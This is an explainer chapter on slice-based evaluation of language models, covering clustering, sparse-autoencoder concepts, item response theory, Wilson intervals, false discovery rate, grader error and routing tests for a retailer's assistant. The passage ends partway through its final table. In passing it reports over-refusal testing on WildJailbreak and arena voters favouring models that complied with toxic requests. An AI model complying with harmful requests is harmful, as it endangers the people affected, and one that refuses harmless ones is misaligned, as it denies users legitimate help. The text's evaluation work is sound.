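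Their best-known example is weaker than it sounds. They describe ARC-Easy as overwhelmed by biology, but in their own breakdown biology makes up 24.1 percent of the items, less than the 32.6 percent in a cluster named "Scientific Principles and Processes". The imbalance also hardly affects the scores they list for five Qwen3 models. Weighting the seven clusters equally would change each model's total by no more than 0.3 points, because accuracy is mostly similar in the large and small clusters. A lopsided benchmark misleads only when accuracy differs between them.

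The clusters are more useful to the retailer than the summary number. However, computing them requires the model's token probabilities. All 36 models had openly available weights, but a company that rents a closed model usually cannot get the full set of probabilities. *AIA²* (2026) clusters on both outputs and text because using outputs alone can group unrelated inputs, and using text alone ignores how the model behaves.

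### Looking for concepts inside the model

A message can involve several things at once, such as a gift card, a date and an angry customer, but clustering puts it in only one group. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting each item belong to many concepts to different degrees.

They take the concepts from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, and another program writes a label for each. For every item, the researchers measure how strongly each concept is active, averaged over the item's tokens. The model's score on a concept is then a weighted average of its marks:

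score = (*m*₁*s*₁ + … + *m*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)

where *m*ᵢ is the mark on item *i*, from 0 to 1, and *s*ᵢ is the concept's strength in that item. If a concept has a strength of 0.9 in an item the model got wrong and 0.1 in one it got right, its score is 0.1. Averaging over benchmarks, each with equal weight, gives an overall score for the concept.

The same strengths show what a benchmark leaves out. About 1 percent of the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B (314) were practically never active across ten benchmarks. One was labelled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which the retailer's assistant should do when a message is vague. The concepts on which Llama did worst included politely declining a request, handling dates and cooking times, and checking for palindromes. Trouble with dates and letters was already well known, which suggests the method finds real weaknesses.

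The concept scores are also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the items, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. But a stable low score does not show that the concept causes the failures. The concept may just tend to appear in hard questions, a problem that Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge but have not solved. The labels can also be misleading. One weak concept was labelled "Image contrast adjustments", although this version of Llama cannot see images and the items behind the label contained editing scripts and Photoshop tutorials.

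The method cannot reveal a concept that the model does not represent at all, however badly the model handles it. A company with a closed model could still try the method, because analysing Llama's results with an autoencoder trained on a different model produced similar themes, though not the same individual concepts.

### Using the results of many models

If many models have answered the same items, their pattern of successes can show which items belong together, with no need to look at the text. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, does this with item response theory, a technique that psychologists developed for exams. In its standard form with two abilities, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

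*P* = σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ − *d*)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, λ₁ and λ₂ are how much the question depends on each, *d* is its difficulty, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A computer estimates all these values together from the table of right and wrong answers.

Ai2 used a program to analyse results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten test safety. Without those labels, the program still found two main abilities that matched this division. Most benchmarks measured what their designers intended. The clearest exception was BBQ, a test of social bias usually counted as a safety benchmark. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety, so a model can do badly on BBQ because it loses track of who is who in the story.

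The method also found slices within benchmarks. WildJailbreak has 2,250 prompts, including 250 harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too much. The harmless prompts depended more on reasoning, while the harmful ones depended on safety. A single average mixes these two abilities, and the harmless prompts make up only 11 percent of it.

When Ai2 hid some answers, BenchMIRT predicted 79 percent of them correctly, compared with 70 percent when assuming that a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. This is decent evidence that an average discards usable information about individual questions. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on the hidden questions.

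The retailer could not fit such a model to results from two candidates, and two broad abilities are too coarse to reveal a weakness on gift cards. The language models in the study all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that benchmark results often differ from the human exam data for which the standard methods were designed. Interest is still growing, and in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted similar models to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The technique seems best suited to people who build or choose benchmarks.

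### Why a weak cluster may not be a real weakness

Chance is the most common reason. Even among 24 slices, one was likely to look bad by luck, and most searches examine far more. *CASPER* (2026) describes a search that tries every combination of attributes and then has to prune the redundant slices. Zeng and colleagues run a significance test at every branch of their tree but do not correct for the number of tests. They suggest adjusting the accuracy threshold instead.

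An easy check is to shuffle the right and wrong marks among the items and rerun the whole search, repeating both steps several times. If the shuffled data regularly produce clusters as bad as the real ones, the search has found no evidence of a real weakness.

Small clusters also make differences between models look bigger than they are. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen3-14B by 83.3 to 66.7 percent on the electromagnetism cluster of a college physics test. Those percentages and the cluster's share of the test imply that the cluster has six questions, so the smaller model got five right and the larger one four.

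In another cluster of about 17 questions from the same test, Qwen3-8B got only three right, compared with 57.8 percent on the whole test. That looks more serious, but the cluster's label, "Physics Phenomena and Applications", could describe nearly any physics question, so a team could not use it to collect more questions of that type or tell a developer what to repair. Bissoto and colleagues had a similar problem with chest X-rays, where the groups they found did not match any recorded attribute well. Someone has to read the items in a cluster and try to write down what they have in common. If two people do this and give different answers, the cluster can't be treated as a slice yet.

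Sometimes a model looks weak on a slice because the marking is faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for questions whose official answer is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items across seven benchmarks, 95 percent were mislabelled. If such items collect in one cluster, a good model will look weak there. Zeng and colleagues found a related problem in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about sensitive communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer the models that complied.

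The opposite error is to miss a real weakness, and rare critical cases are the easiest to miss. A program might group the 20 fraud reports with the 80 refund requests, since both mention cards and money. Model A would score 80 percent on that cluster, low enough for someone to read the errors and notice the fraud reports. If the cluster also included the 200 order messages, the score would be 90 percent and people might not look. Many methods also skip small groups on purpose, as the k-means study did with groups of 100 images or fewer.

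Some methods find unlabelled weak slices much better than others. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compared several on image sets where the weak groups were already known. On one set, its method beat George, the clustering method from *No Subclass Left Behind*, by up to about 65 percentage points at picking out images from the right group. CB-SLICE builds slices only from the model's errors, which probably helps. No search can find a kind of request that is absent from the benchmark, and finding no weak slices is no reason to drop fraud from the slice plan.

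### Confirming a slice on fresh items

The search picks out the slices that look worst, so a slice's score on the data used to find it will usually be too low. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats slice-finding methods as sources of candidates, provided the team validates the candidates separately.

The simplest way to check a weak slice is to split the benchmark at random before starting, search one part and score the other. Bissoto and colleagues fitted their groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, so the 5 percent figure for skin lesions is not just a product of the search. Zeng and colleagues placed unseen items on the branches of their tree, and accuracy on the weak branches generally stayed below the threshold. This also held when they built the tree from one mathematics benchmark and took the new items from another.

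Splitting works badly for small slices, because half of the retailer's benchmark would contain only about ten fraud reports. It is better to collect new items, which requires a definition of the slice that a person can apply without knowing how the model did. Suppose 30 of the 700 general questions mention gift cards, and model A got 24 of them right, or 80 percent. The team might define the slice as "the customer asks how to buy, use or check the balance of a gift card". Someone who has not seen the results then pulls 100 such messages from recent conversations, and the team decides in advance what score would count as a problem. If model A gets 97 right, the original six errors were probably bad luck. If it gets 82 right, gift cards need their own row in the slice plan, with an owner.

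Finding 100 messages about gift cards is easy because a keyword search will turn up most of them. Finding 100 in which the customer is being sarcastic is much harder. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies how to reduce the labour in such cases. A program proposes items that may belong to the slice, a person accepts or rejects them, and the program uses those answers to choose the next ones. In tests on toxic comments, the best versions selected the items whose membership in the slice was most uncertain. On several slices, they came close to full accuracy with 2 to 10 percent of the labels.

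Evaluators should also run the new items on at least one other model. If model B does equally badly on gift cards, the questions may be hard or the store's policy page may be wrong, and changing models will not help.

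## Getting a trustworthy score for each slice

Model B scored 95 percent on all four of the retailer's slices, but some of those scores are better evidence than others. The fraud score comes from 20 reports and the general score from 700 questions, so the fraud score is a much less reliable guide to how the model will handle next month's cases.

A confidence interval estimates how far a slice's measured score may be from its true accuracy. If someone ran the test many times on fresh items and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

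| Slice | Model B correct | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 665 of 700 | 93.1% to 96.4% |
| Orders | 190 of 200 | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| Refunds | 76 of 80 | 87.8% to 98.0% |
| Fraud reports | 19 of 20 | 76.4% to 99.1% |

The interval for fraud is seven times as wide as the one for general questions. In its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST asks evaluators to give intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims, according to Executive Gov. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics.

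### Intervals for small slices

The textbook 95 percent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 85 to 105 percent, which is impossible, and for 20 out of 20 it shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. They also simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and found that, even with 100 items, the textbook interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed items, also missed the true accuracy too often.

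The Wilson interval did well at every size they tried, and the table above uses it. With *a* for the score, *n* for the number of items and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The formula gives an interval containing every accuracy consistent with the observed score. It calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the score, so the interval never shrinks to zero width. A simple Bayesian interval, which initially treats all accuracies as equally likely, did equally well, and the two intervals are almost identical for a score of 19 out of 20.

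Model A got 8 of the 20 fraud reports right, so its interval is about 22 to 61 percent. Model B's is about 76 to 99 percent. The intervals do not overlap, which is strong evidence that the models differ on fraud.

But twenty reports are too few to show that model B is good. Suppose the head of fraud wants a floor of 90 percent, the minimum a model must score on the slice before release. Model B's 95 percent is above that floor, but a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90 percent would get at least 19 out of 20 right in 39 percent of tests, and one with a true accuracy of 80 percent would do so in 7 percent.

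Smaller differences between candidates are harder to detect. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets on a small model, using 120 tickets, and then simulated what a developer would conclude from only 20 of them. Picking the highest-scoring prompt gave a suboptimal one 43 percent of the time. In one 20-ticket sample, the best prompts scored 65 percent and the worst 35, but their Wilson intervals overlapped, running from 43 to 82 and from 18 to 57. A proper comparison of every pair of prompts ruled out the worst prompt in 3 percent of the 20-ticket samples and 97 percent of the 80-ticket ones.

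### How many items a floor needs

If a model's true accuracy is 90 percent, the probability that it gets all of *n* independent items right is 0.9 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 29. So 29 successes without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, that accuracy is above 90 percent. The same calculation works for other minimum accuracies, and a slightly longer one allows for a single error.

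| Accuracy to show | Items needed with no errors | Items needed with one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The team has to fix the number of items in advance. If it keeps adding items until the model passes, a mediocre model gets many chances to pass by luck.

These are the smallest tests that can demonstrate a given accuracy, and a good model will often fail them. A model that is right 95 percent of the time has only a 23 percent chance of making no errors on 29 reports. With 200 reports and up to 12 errors allowed, its chance of demonstrating accuracy above 90 percent rises to about 80 percent. This kind of calculation is called a power analysis, and NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government evaluators, recommends using it to choose the number of items.

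### Repeated runs and clustered items

Running each fraud report ten times produces 200 answers, but the formula shouldn't treat them as 200 independent answers, because the ten answers to one report are about the same customer and the same scam. If model A misreads a report about a cloned card, running that report again mostly shows how consistently the model misreads it.

With *n* different items and *r* runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

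√((between + within/*r*) / *n*)

where "between" is the variance of the items' success rates and "within" is the average variance of a model's marks on the same item. More runs shrink only the second part. Suppose that for model A the two parts are 0.18 and 0.06. One run per report gives a standard error of 11.0 points, ten runs give 9.6, and a thousand would still give 9.5. Treating the 200 answers as separate items would give 3.5. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites a 2024 paper by Miller in support of a similar gap: correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually reported.

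NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test's own items, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar items. Enough repeated runs can determine benchmark accuracy almost exactly but leave generalized accuracy uncertain, so two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second. Repeated runs still help find unstable answers, but a router test that sends a few distinct prompts hundreds of times has only a few items.

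The same problem arises whenever items come in groups, or clusters, such as several messages from one customer or several rewordings of one complaint. Suppose the staff write five versions of each fraud report, making 100 items, and model A gets 40 right:

- all five versions of 6 reports,
- three versions of 3 reports,
- one version of 1 report,
- none of the versions of the other 10.

Bowyer and colleagues give a formula for the clustered standard error. At 40 percent accuracy, the evaluator would expect two right answers per report. The evaluator subtracts two from the actual number for each report, which gives 3, 1, −1 or −2, then squares these differences and adds them up over the 20 reports to get 98. The square root of 98 is 9.9, and dividing by the 100 items gives a standard error of 9.9 percentage points. The resulting interval is 21 to 59 percent, whereas ignoring the clusters would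 give 30 to 50 percent. The 100 clustered items give about as much precision as 24 unrelated ones.

This formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend a method that assumes each cluster has its own success rate, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. A program tries many combinations of overall accuracy and scatter, weights each by how well it fits the observed counts, and computes the interval from the weighted results. Only this method had the right coverage at every size they tested, but they simulated the data from the same kind of statistical model, which favours it.

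The formula does not apply to scores that are not simple averages. For these, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses a bootstrap that resamples the original items and keeps all the variants of each one together. This is reasonable with hundreds of original items, but with 20 the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

### Testing many slices at once

Suppose the retailer divides its traffic into 50 slices of 20 items, and the assistant's true accuracy is 90 percent on each slice. Any given slice has only a 1.1 percent chance of scoring 70 percent or less, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 43 percent. If that happens, whoever is responsible for the slice may spend a week looking for a fault that does not exist.

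One solution is to demand so much evidence from each slice that even a single false alarm is unlikely. That becomes very strict with 50 slices. A more forgiving aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the share of flagged slices that are false alarms, averaged over many such audits. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. For each slice, work out its p-value, which here is the probability of a score at least as low if the true accuracy were 90 percent.
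2. Sort the slices from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Choose a limit *q*, such as 10 percent. Find the last slice in the order whose p-value is no more than *q* times its rank, divided by the number of slices.
4. Flag that slice and all those before it.

With 50 slices and *q* = 10 percent, the cut-off is 0.002 for the first slice, 0.004 for the second, and so on. A score of 14 out of 20 has a p-value of 0.011, which is above the first cut-off, so the procedure does not flag a slice with that score if it is the only low one. But if six slices score 14 out of 20, their p-values are below the sixth cut-off of 0.012, and the procedure flags all six. Chance alone would produce only about 0.6 such slices among 50, so most of the six are probably real weaknesses. Model A's 8 out of 20 on fraud has a p-value below one in ten million, so the procedure would flag it whatever the other slices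 scored.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the procedure to all 166 of its significance tests, with a limit of 5 percent, and 77 remained significant. On average, no more than about four of the 77 should be false positives, but the procedure cannot identify which. It is valid when the tests are independent or have a common form of positive dependence, which is plausible for slices that share items. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies a related procedure to AI agents that search for another model's behaviours, a setting in which the number of candidate findings can grow quickly.

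The correction can remove nearly every apparent pattern. *Measurement Under Selection* looked for patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions about long documents. Of 34 properties of the questions, 20 seemed to change the error rate by at least 10 points. Only one of the 20 was significant when tested alone, and none was significant after the correction. The property that was significant alone showed a difference of 36 points in the data that suggested it and 5 points in the data held back for checking.

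The other slices may still have problems. In simulations with similar sample sizes, the study's checking procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10 percent of the time, and it detected differences about four times out of five only when they reached 36 to 47 points. A team that names fraud as business-critical before the test should therefore judge it by its own interval instead of testing it together with 49 less important slices.

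### Borrowing strength from other slices

The procedure decides which slices to flag but leaves their scores as they were, and the lowest of 50 scores is probably too low. Partial pooling adjusts for this by moving each score towards the overall average. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the idea for language-model tests: items with few observations move a long way, while those with many stay close to their own data. In the simplest version,

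estimate = *s* × slice score + (1 − *s*) × average score

*s* = *d*² / (*d*² + *v*/*n*)

where *d* is the standard deviation of the slices' true accuracies, *v* is the variance of a single mark and *n* is the number of items in the slice. Suppose the average is 90 percent, which makes *v* 0.09, and true accuracies typically vary by 5 points from slice to slice. A slice that scores 70 percent on 20 items then gets an estimate of 83 percent. If it had scored 70 percent on 200 items, the estimate would be 73. In practice a program estimates *d* from the data and gives an interval as well.

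Clinical researchers use the same approach for groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical drug trials that pooled estimates can predict better than separate ones. Keller and colleagues present a related technique for AI, generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. On results from 22 models and three benchmarks, this technique gave narrower intervals than simple averaging. It needs more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

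Pooling depends most on the assumption that the slices resemble one another. With the numbers above, it would raise model A's fraud score from 40 percent to 72 percent, well above the top of the slice's own interval. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found a similar problem in school test results for small groups of pupils. Heavy pooling made the intervals more reliable, but it increased the error of the estimates when a group differed from the groups it was pooled with. Pooling suits a long list of ordinary topics, but a business-critical slice is on the list because it may be unlike the rest, so its raw count should always appear beside any pooled figure.

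### When the grader makes more mistakes on some slices

All these calculations assume the marks are right. Many teams have a language model mark the answers, and its mistakes may be concentrated in one slice.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) examined an automatic scorer that checked for unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Rules marked the easy responses, and a model judge marked the ambiguous ones. Crayton measured the scorer's quality with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that were bad) with recall (the share of bad responses that were flagged). F1 was .669 across 550 responses, with .762 on those marked by the rules and .545 on those marked by the judge, which missed about half of the unsupported claims. Crayton had deliberately filled this sample with hard cases, and the hardest went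 to the judge, so the gap does not prove that the judge was worse than the rules would have been on the same responses. The reference marks also came from a language model instead of a person.

Crayton's main argument is that good overall accuracy does not make a comparison valid. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, F1 was high, at .916. Yet the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that the scorer flagged, ranged from 2.6 percent (1 of 38) to 33.3 percent (7 of 21) across six ways of prompting the model, though a statistical test could not rule out chance. Scoring the same 300 cases under different prompts gave stronger evidence. The automatic scorer put the rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher when the user expressed confidence in the model than when the user neutrally asked it to reconsider. In the reference marks, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval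 that included zero.

The arithmetic carries over to slices. Let *p* be a slice's true accuracy, α the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and β the share of right answers that it fails. The grader then shifts the slice's score by

α(1 − *p*) − β*p*

Suppose the retailer's grader passes 10 percent of wrong answers and fails 5 percent of right ones, whatever the subject. It then lowers Model A's score on general questions from 98 to about 93 percent and raises its score on fraud from 40 to 44 percent. The gap between the slices looks smaller than it is, even though the grader's error rates are the same for both. If the grader instead passes half the wrong answers on fraud, perhaps because they sound reassuring, the fraud score rises to 68 percent. The grader's overall agreement with human markers falls only from 94.8 to 94.3 percent, because so few of the benchmark's questions are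 about fraud.

NAAIMES recommends checking model graders against human marks on a representative sample. To score slices, the sample has to represent each one, because 100 random items would include only about two fraud reports. There are only 20 fraud reports, so a person should mark them all.

For larger slices, prediction-powered inference uses a few human marks to correct a score based on many automatic ones. Suppose an automatic grader passes 68 percent of 200 answers in the fraud slice. A person marks 30 of them, chosen at random, and passes 12, while the grader passed 20 of the same 30. The grader's pass rate on this sample is too high by 8 out of 30, or 27 points. Subtracting that from 68 percent gives a corrected score of about 41 percent.

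A refined version relies less on the grader when its marks carry little information. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human marks the combination is worth:

*m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*n*))

Here *m* is the number of human marks, *n* is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between human and automatic marks. If ρ² is 0.6, the 30 human marks combined with the automatic marks are as informative as 61 human marks alone. For the lenient fraud grader, ρ² is only about 0.22, so the equivalent is 37 and the grader adds little. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human marks per condition, never fewer than 15, and abandoning a grader whose ρ² is below 0.2. The team also has to tune the grader on separate items, or the correction will underestimate the grader's errors.

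A judge's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with those of human markers. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, a judge agreed closely with human markers but favoured long answers. Its scores showed no benefit from a plainer writing style until they were corrected with 15 human-marked items per style, after which they showed an improvement of 1.4 points out of 25.

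### What to do when a slice is too small

Collecting more items of the same kind is usually the best option. If fraud makes up 5 percent of traffic, staff would have to read about 4,000 random messages to find 200 fraud reports. With 200 reports, a score of 40 percent would have an interval of 33 to 47 percent. Taking reports from the fraud team's case files is much quicker, but it leaves out those that nobody recognised as fraud, which may also be the hardest for the assistant. Either way, the overall score then needs reweighting to match live traffic.

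If too few real examples exist, people who know the work can write new ones. Each should describe a different situation, because ten rewordings of one scam form a cluster. Invented messages tend to be clearer than real ones, so the team should score them separately until it has evidence that both kinds are equally difficult for the model.

Merging slices requires no new test cases, and it makes sense when the same fault would probably affect all of them and their errors are about equally serious. Spanish refund requests and Spanish order questions might meet these conditions, but fraud and refunds do not. On fraud and refunds combined, model A gets 80 out of 100 right, with an interval of 71 to 87 percent that includes neither its 90 percent on refunds nor its 40 percent on fraud. Evaluators should choose the slices and decide which to merge before anyone sees the scores.

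Sometimes a slice has too few items to show whether a model is good enough. The retailer could report that model B handled 19 of 20 fraud reports correctly, that its true accuracy is probably between 76 and 99 percent, and that the test therefore does not show whether it meets a 90 percent floor. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A small slice can still reveal a severe failure. A model that was right 90 percent of the time would get five out of five fraud reports wrong only once in 100,000 such tests, so a team that sees this can act without collecting more examples.

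## Testing a request router route by route

Suppose the retailer's assistant fails on half of its fraud reports. The score does not show whether the fraud handler gave bad answers or never received the messages. To find out, the team has to test the router separately. (Some routers choose between models to save money, which calls for other tests. The retailer's router chooses between handlers.)

The router handles each request first. It writes a small control record that other software acts on and the customer never sees. In *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, Zhou and Chan (2026) tested a router whose record has five fields: the route, a confidence value, a flag for consulting stored memory, a flag for calling a tool, and a short reason. For the message "someone has used my card", the retailer's router might write "fraud", 0.9, yes, no and "reports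 card misuse". Such records are usually in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read.

A record is useful only if the software can read it, the route is right, and the router has accounted for anything relevant the customer said earlier. A router can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own score.

### A confusion table

A confusion table shows where the messages for each route end up. Suppose the staff run the router on their 1,000 benchmark messages and get these counts:

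| Right route | Sent to general | Sent to orders | Sent to refunds | Sent to fraud | Unreadable record | Total | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 686 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 700 | 98% |
| Orders | 6 | 188 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 200 | 94% |
| Refunds | 3 | 4 | 72 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 90% |
| Fraud | 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 45% |
| Total | 698 | 201 | 86 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | |
| Precision | 98% | 94% | 84% | 90% | | | |

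The router sends 955 of the 1,000 messages to the right route, so its accuracy is 95.5 percent. Recall is the share of messages belonging to a route that are sent there. For fraud it is only 45 percent, and the 95 percent interval is wide, from 26 to 66 percent, because there are just 20 fraud reports. Precision is the share of messages sent to a route that belong there. For fraud it is 90 percent. The fraud team would probably notice nothing wrong, since nine of the ten messages it receives are real fraud reports.

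The fraud row also shows where the other 11 reports went. Six went to the refund handler, so a developer might start by rewriting the refund route's description to exclude payments the customer did not make.

When the mix of traffic changes, a route's precision changes too, but its recall stays the same as long as the messages within the route stay similar. On the benchmark, where fraud reports are 2 percent of all messages, they make up 6 of the 86 messages sent to refunds, or 7 percent. If they are 5 percent of live traffic, they make up about 16 percent of the messages sent to refunds, although the router makes the same mistakes at the same rates. The team should therefore calculate precision using each route's share of live traffic.

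Unreadable records need their own column. If the team dropped them before scoring, fraud recall would rise from 9 out of 20 to 9 out of 19, and a router that often produced unreadable records could look excellent.

Precision and recall together give each route an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for fraud is 0.60. Averaging F1 over the four routes with equal weights gives a macro-F1 of 0.85, well below the accuracy of 0.955. A gap like that is a good reason to look at the table, but macro-F1 is a poor basis for choosing a router because F1 gives equal weight to a missed fraud report and a false alarm.

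### When one route dominates

Accuracy is even less informative when most requests belong to one route. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the router in an IBM system that helps engineers monitor software. The router chooses among four routes, and 289 of the 351 test requests belonged to the same one, which matches data fields between products. A router that always chose that route would have an accuracy of 0.82 and a macro-F1 of 0.23. The system's language-model router had an accuracy of 0.943 and a macro-F1 of 0.827.

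Another router tested used keyword rules. Its accuracy was above 0.9 because nearly all requests for the largest route began with "map", but it almost never recognised requests for a data query. Most of those were requests to show or display something, so the rules sent them to the agent that draws charts, or to no agent. The deployed router applies the rules first and uses the language model only when no rule matches, so it repeats the rules' mistakes on requests that the model would have routed correctly.

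Macro-F1 also has a weakness in this test, because one route had only three requests but accounted for a quarter of the score.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes 26 cases written to isolate the weakness of keyword routing. In the 16 easy cases, the flags attached to a task agreed with its description, and in the 10 hard ones they were missing or misleading. A router that relied on keywords and flags got every easy case right and every hard case wrong, for an overall accuracy of 62 percent. A simple program that compared the words of the description with a fixed text for each route got 14 easy cases and all 10 hard ones right. A router based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 26 right.

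That 62 percent depends on how many misleading cases the researchers chose to write, so it doesn't predict accuracy on live traffic. The zero is more useful, although with only ten cases the true accuracy could be as high as 28 percent. The retailer could write similar cases, such as "I want my money back for an order I never placed", which sounds like a refund request but reports fraud.

### Valid records with the wrong contents

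Many providers can force a model's output to follow a schema, which specifies the fields and the kinds of values they may hold. This prevents most unreadable records, but it doesn't ensure that "refunds" was the right route.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models turn 300 restaurant orders into structured records. With the schema enforced, every record was valid. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3 percent of the orders fully right, and the weakest, Gemma 2 2B, got 2.0 percent. In 41.7 percent of cases, Gemma accepted an order it should have stopped, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy.

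GPT-OSS, the best model overall, got only 37 percent of the orders that conflicted with the customer's diet fully right. Llama 3.1 8B got 77 percent of them fully right, despite scoring only 36 percent overall. But GPT-OSS never accepted an order it should have stopped, so its mistakes on these orders were less dangerous than you would expect from its score.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gap. Nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best filled in only 83.0 percent of the values correctly from text and 23.7 percent from audio. A correct answer in invalid JSON is as useless to the software that receives it as a wrong answer, so *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) counts an output as accurate only if the answer is correct and the JSON is valid.

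A router can produce a valid record that names the right service and still be wrong about whether to go ahead. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service routing at a financial institution in *Route Before Response*. They scored the whole decision: the service, the item it concerns (usually an investment fund), and whether to proceed, ask for clarification, defer, hand over to a person or refuse. One router was given the current system state but no written rules about when to stop. On 200 requests, all its records were valid and it chose the right service 94.0 percent of the time, but only 41.0 percent of its complete decisions were right. It went ahead in 96 of the 126 cases where it should have stopped.

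When the same model also received the rules, it got 95.5 percent of the complete decisions right, so the problem was mostly missing information. Testing only the service label would not have exposed this problem.

Cao and colleagues count false dispatches, where the system goes ahead when it should stop, separately from false blocks, where it stops when it should go ahead. The retailer needs both counts for payouts and cancellations.

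The researchers also built 40 pairs of cases with identical requests and one difference in the facts about the system, such as whether the customer had permission. A pair counts as correct only if both decisions are right, so a router that always refuses scores zero. The router without rules got 4 pairs right, and the one with rules got all 40. In RouteBR, the researchers' own design, a model proposes the service and ordinary code applies the rules. It got 37 pairs right, and its 97.5 percent on the main test was not significantly better than 95.5 percent. The researchers invented the rules and system states, so these scores may not hold in a working bank, but the paired test is easy to copy. The retailer could send "cancel my order" twice, once for an order still in the warehouse and once for an order already on its way.

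### Conversations with interruptions

Sometimes the right route depends on an earlier message. A customer reports a stolen card, asks about opening hours, and then writes, "So what happens now?" That last message belongs on the fraud route, though its wording doesn't show that.

Whether a voice agent resumes an interrupted task can depend on the kind of interruption. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupted five voice agents while they were reporting results to a user. On average, they returned to the unfinished report 74 percent of the time after a pause, but only 49 percent after the user asked a question. Every agent answered the question, so a test that scored only the next reply would have missed the failure to resume. These agents were doing more than routing, but a router's test set should also include both pauses and questions.

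State retention needs a score of its own, calculated only on messages whose right route depends on what came before.

### One routing task in 48 configurations

Zhou and Chan measured format, routing and state retention on the same task. Their router had four routes, called chat, task, dev and doc, with dev for developers' requests. They ran it on models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) in four output modes:

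- In minimal JSON, the model writes the whole record and has a small allowance of output tokens.
- High-budget JSON is the same with a much larger allowance.
- The mode labelled MJS also produces JSON. Its name comes from streaming, which means sending the output piece by piece as the model writes it.
- In compressed mode, the model writes a short code, and ordinary software expands it into the full record.

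They tried each combination with limited and unlimited settings, and with and without streaming, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations. They ran 324 requests through each, for a total of 15,552.

Compressed mode used 57 to 65 percent fewer tokens than minimal JSON and reduced the median response time by 12 percent on Gemini, 25 percent on Llama and 37 percent on OpenAI. The table compares their correctness, in percent.

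| Models and mode | Valid format | Right route, all requests | Right route, chat | Right route, dev | State retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, minimal JSON | 100.0 | 86.11 | 88.89 | 88.89 | 75.0 |
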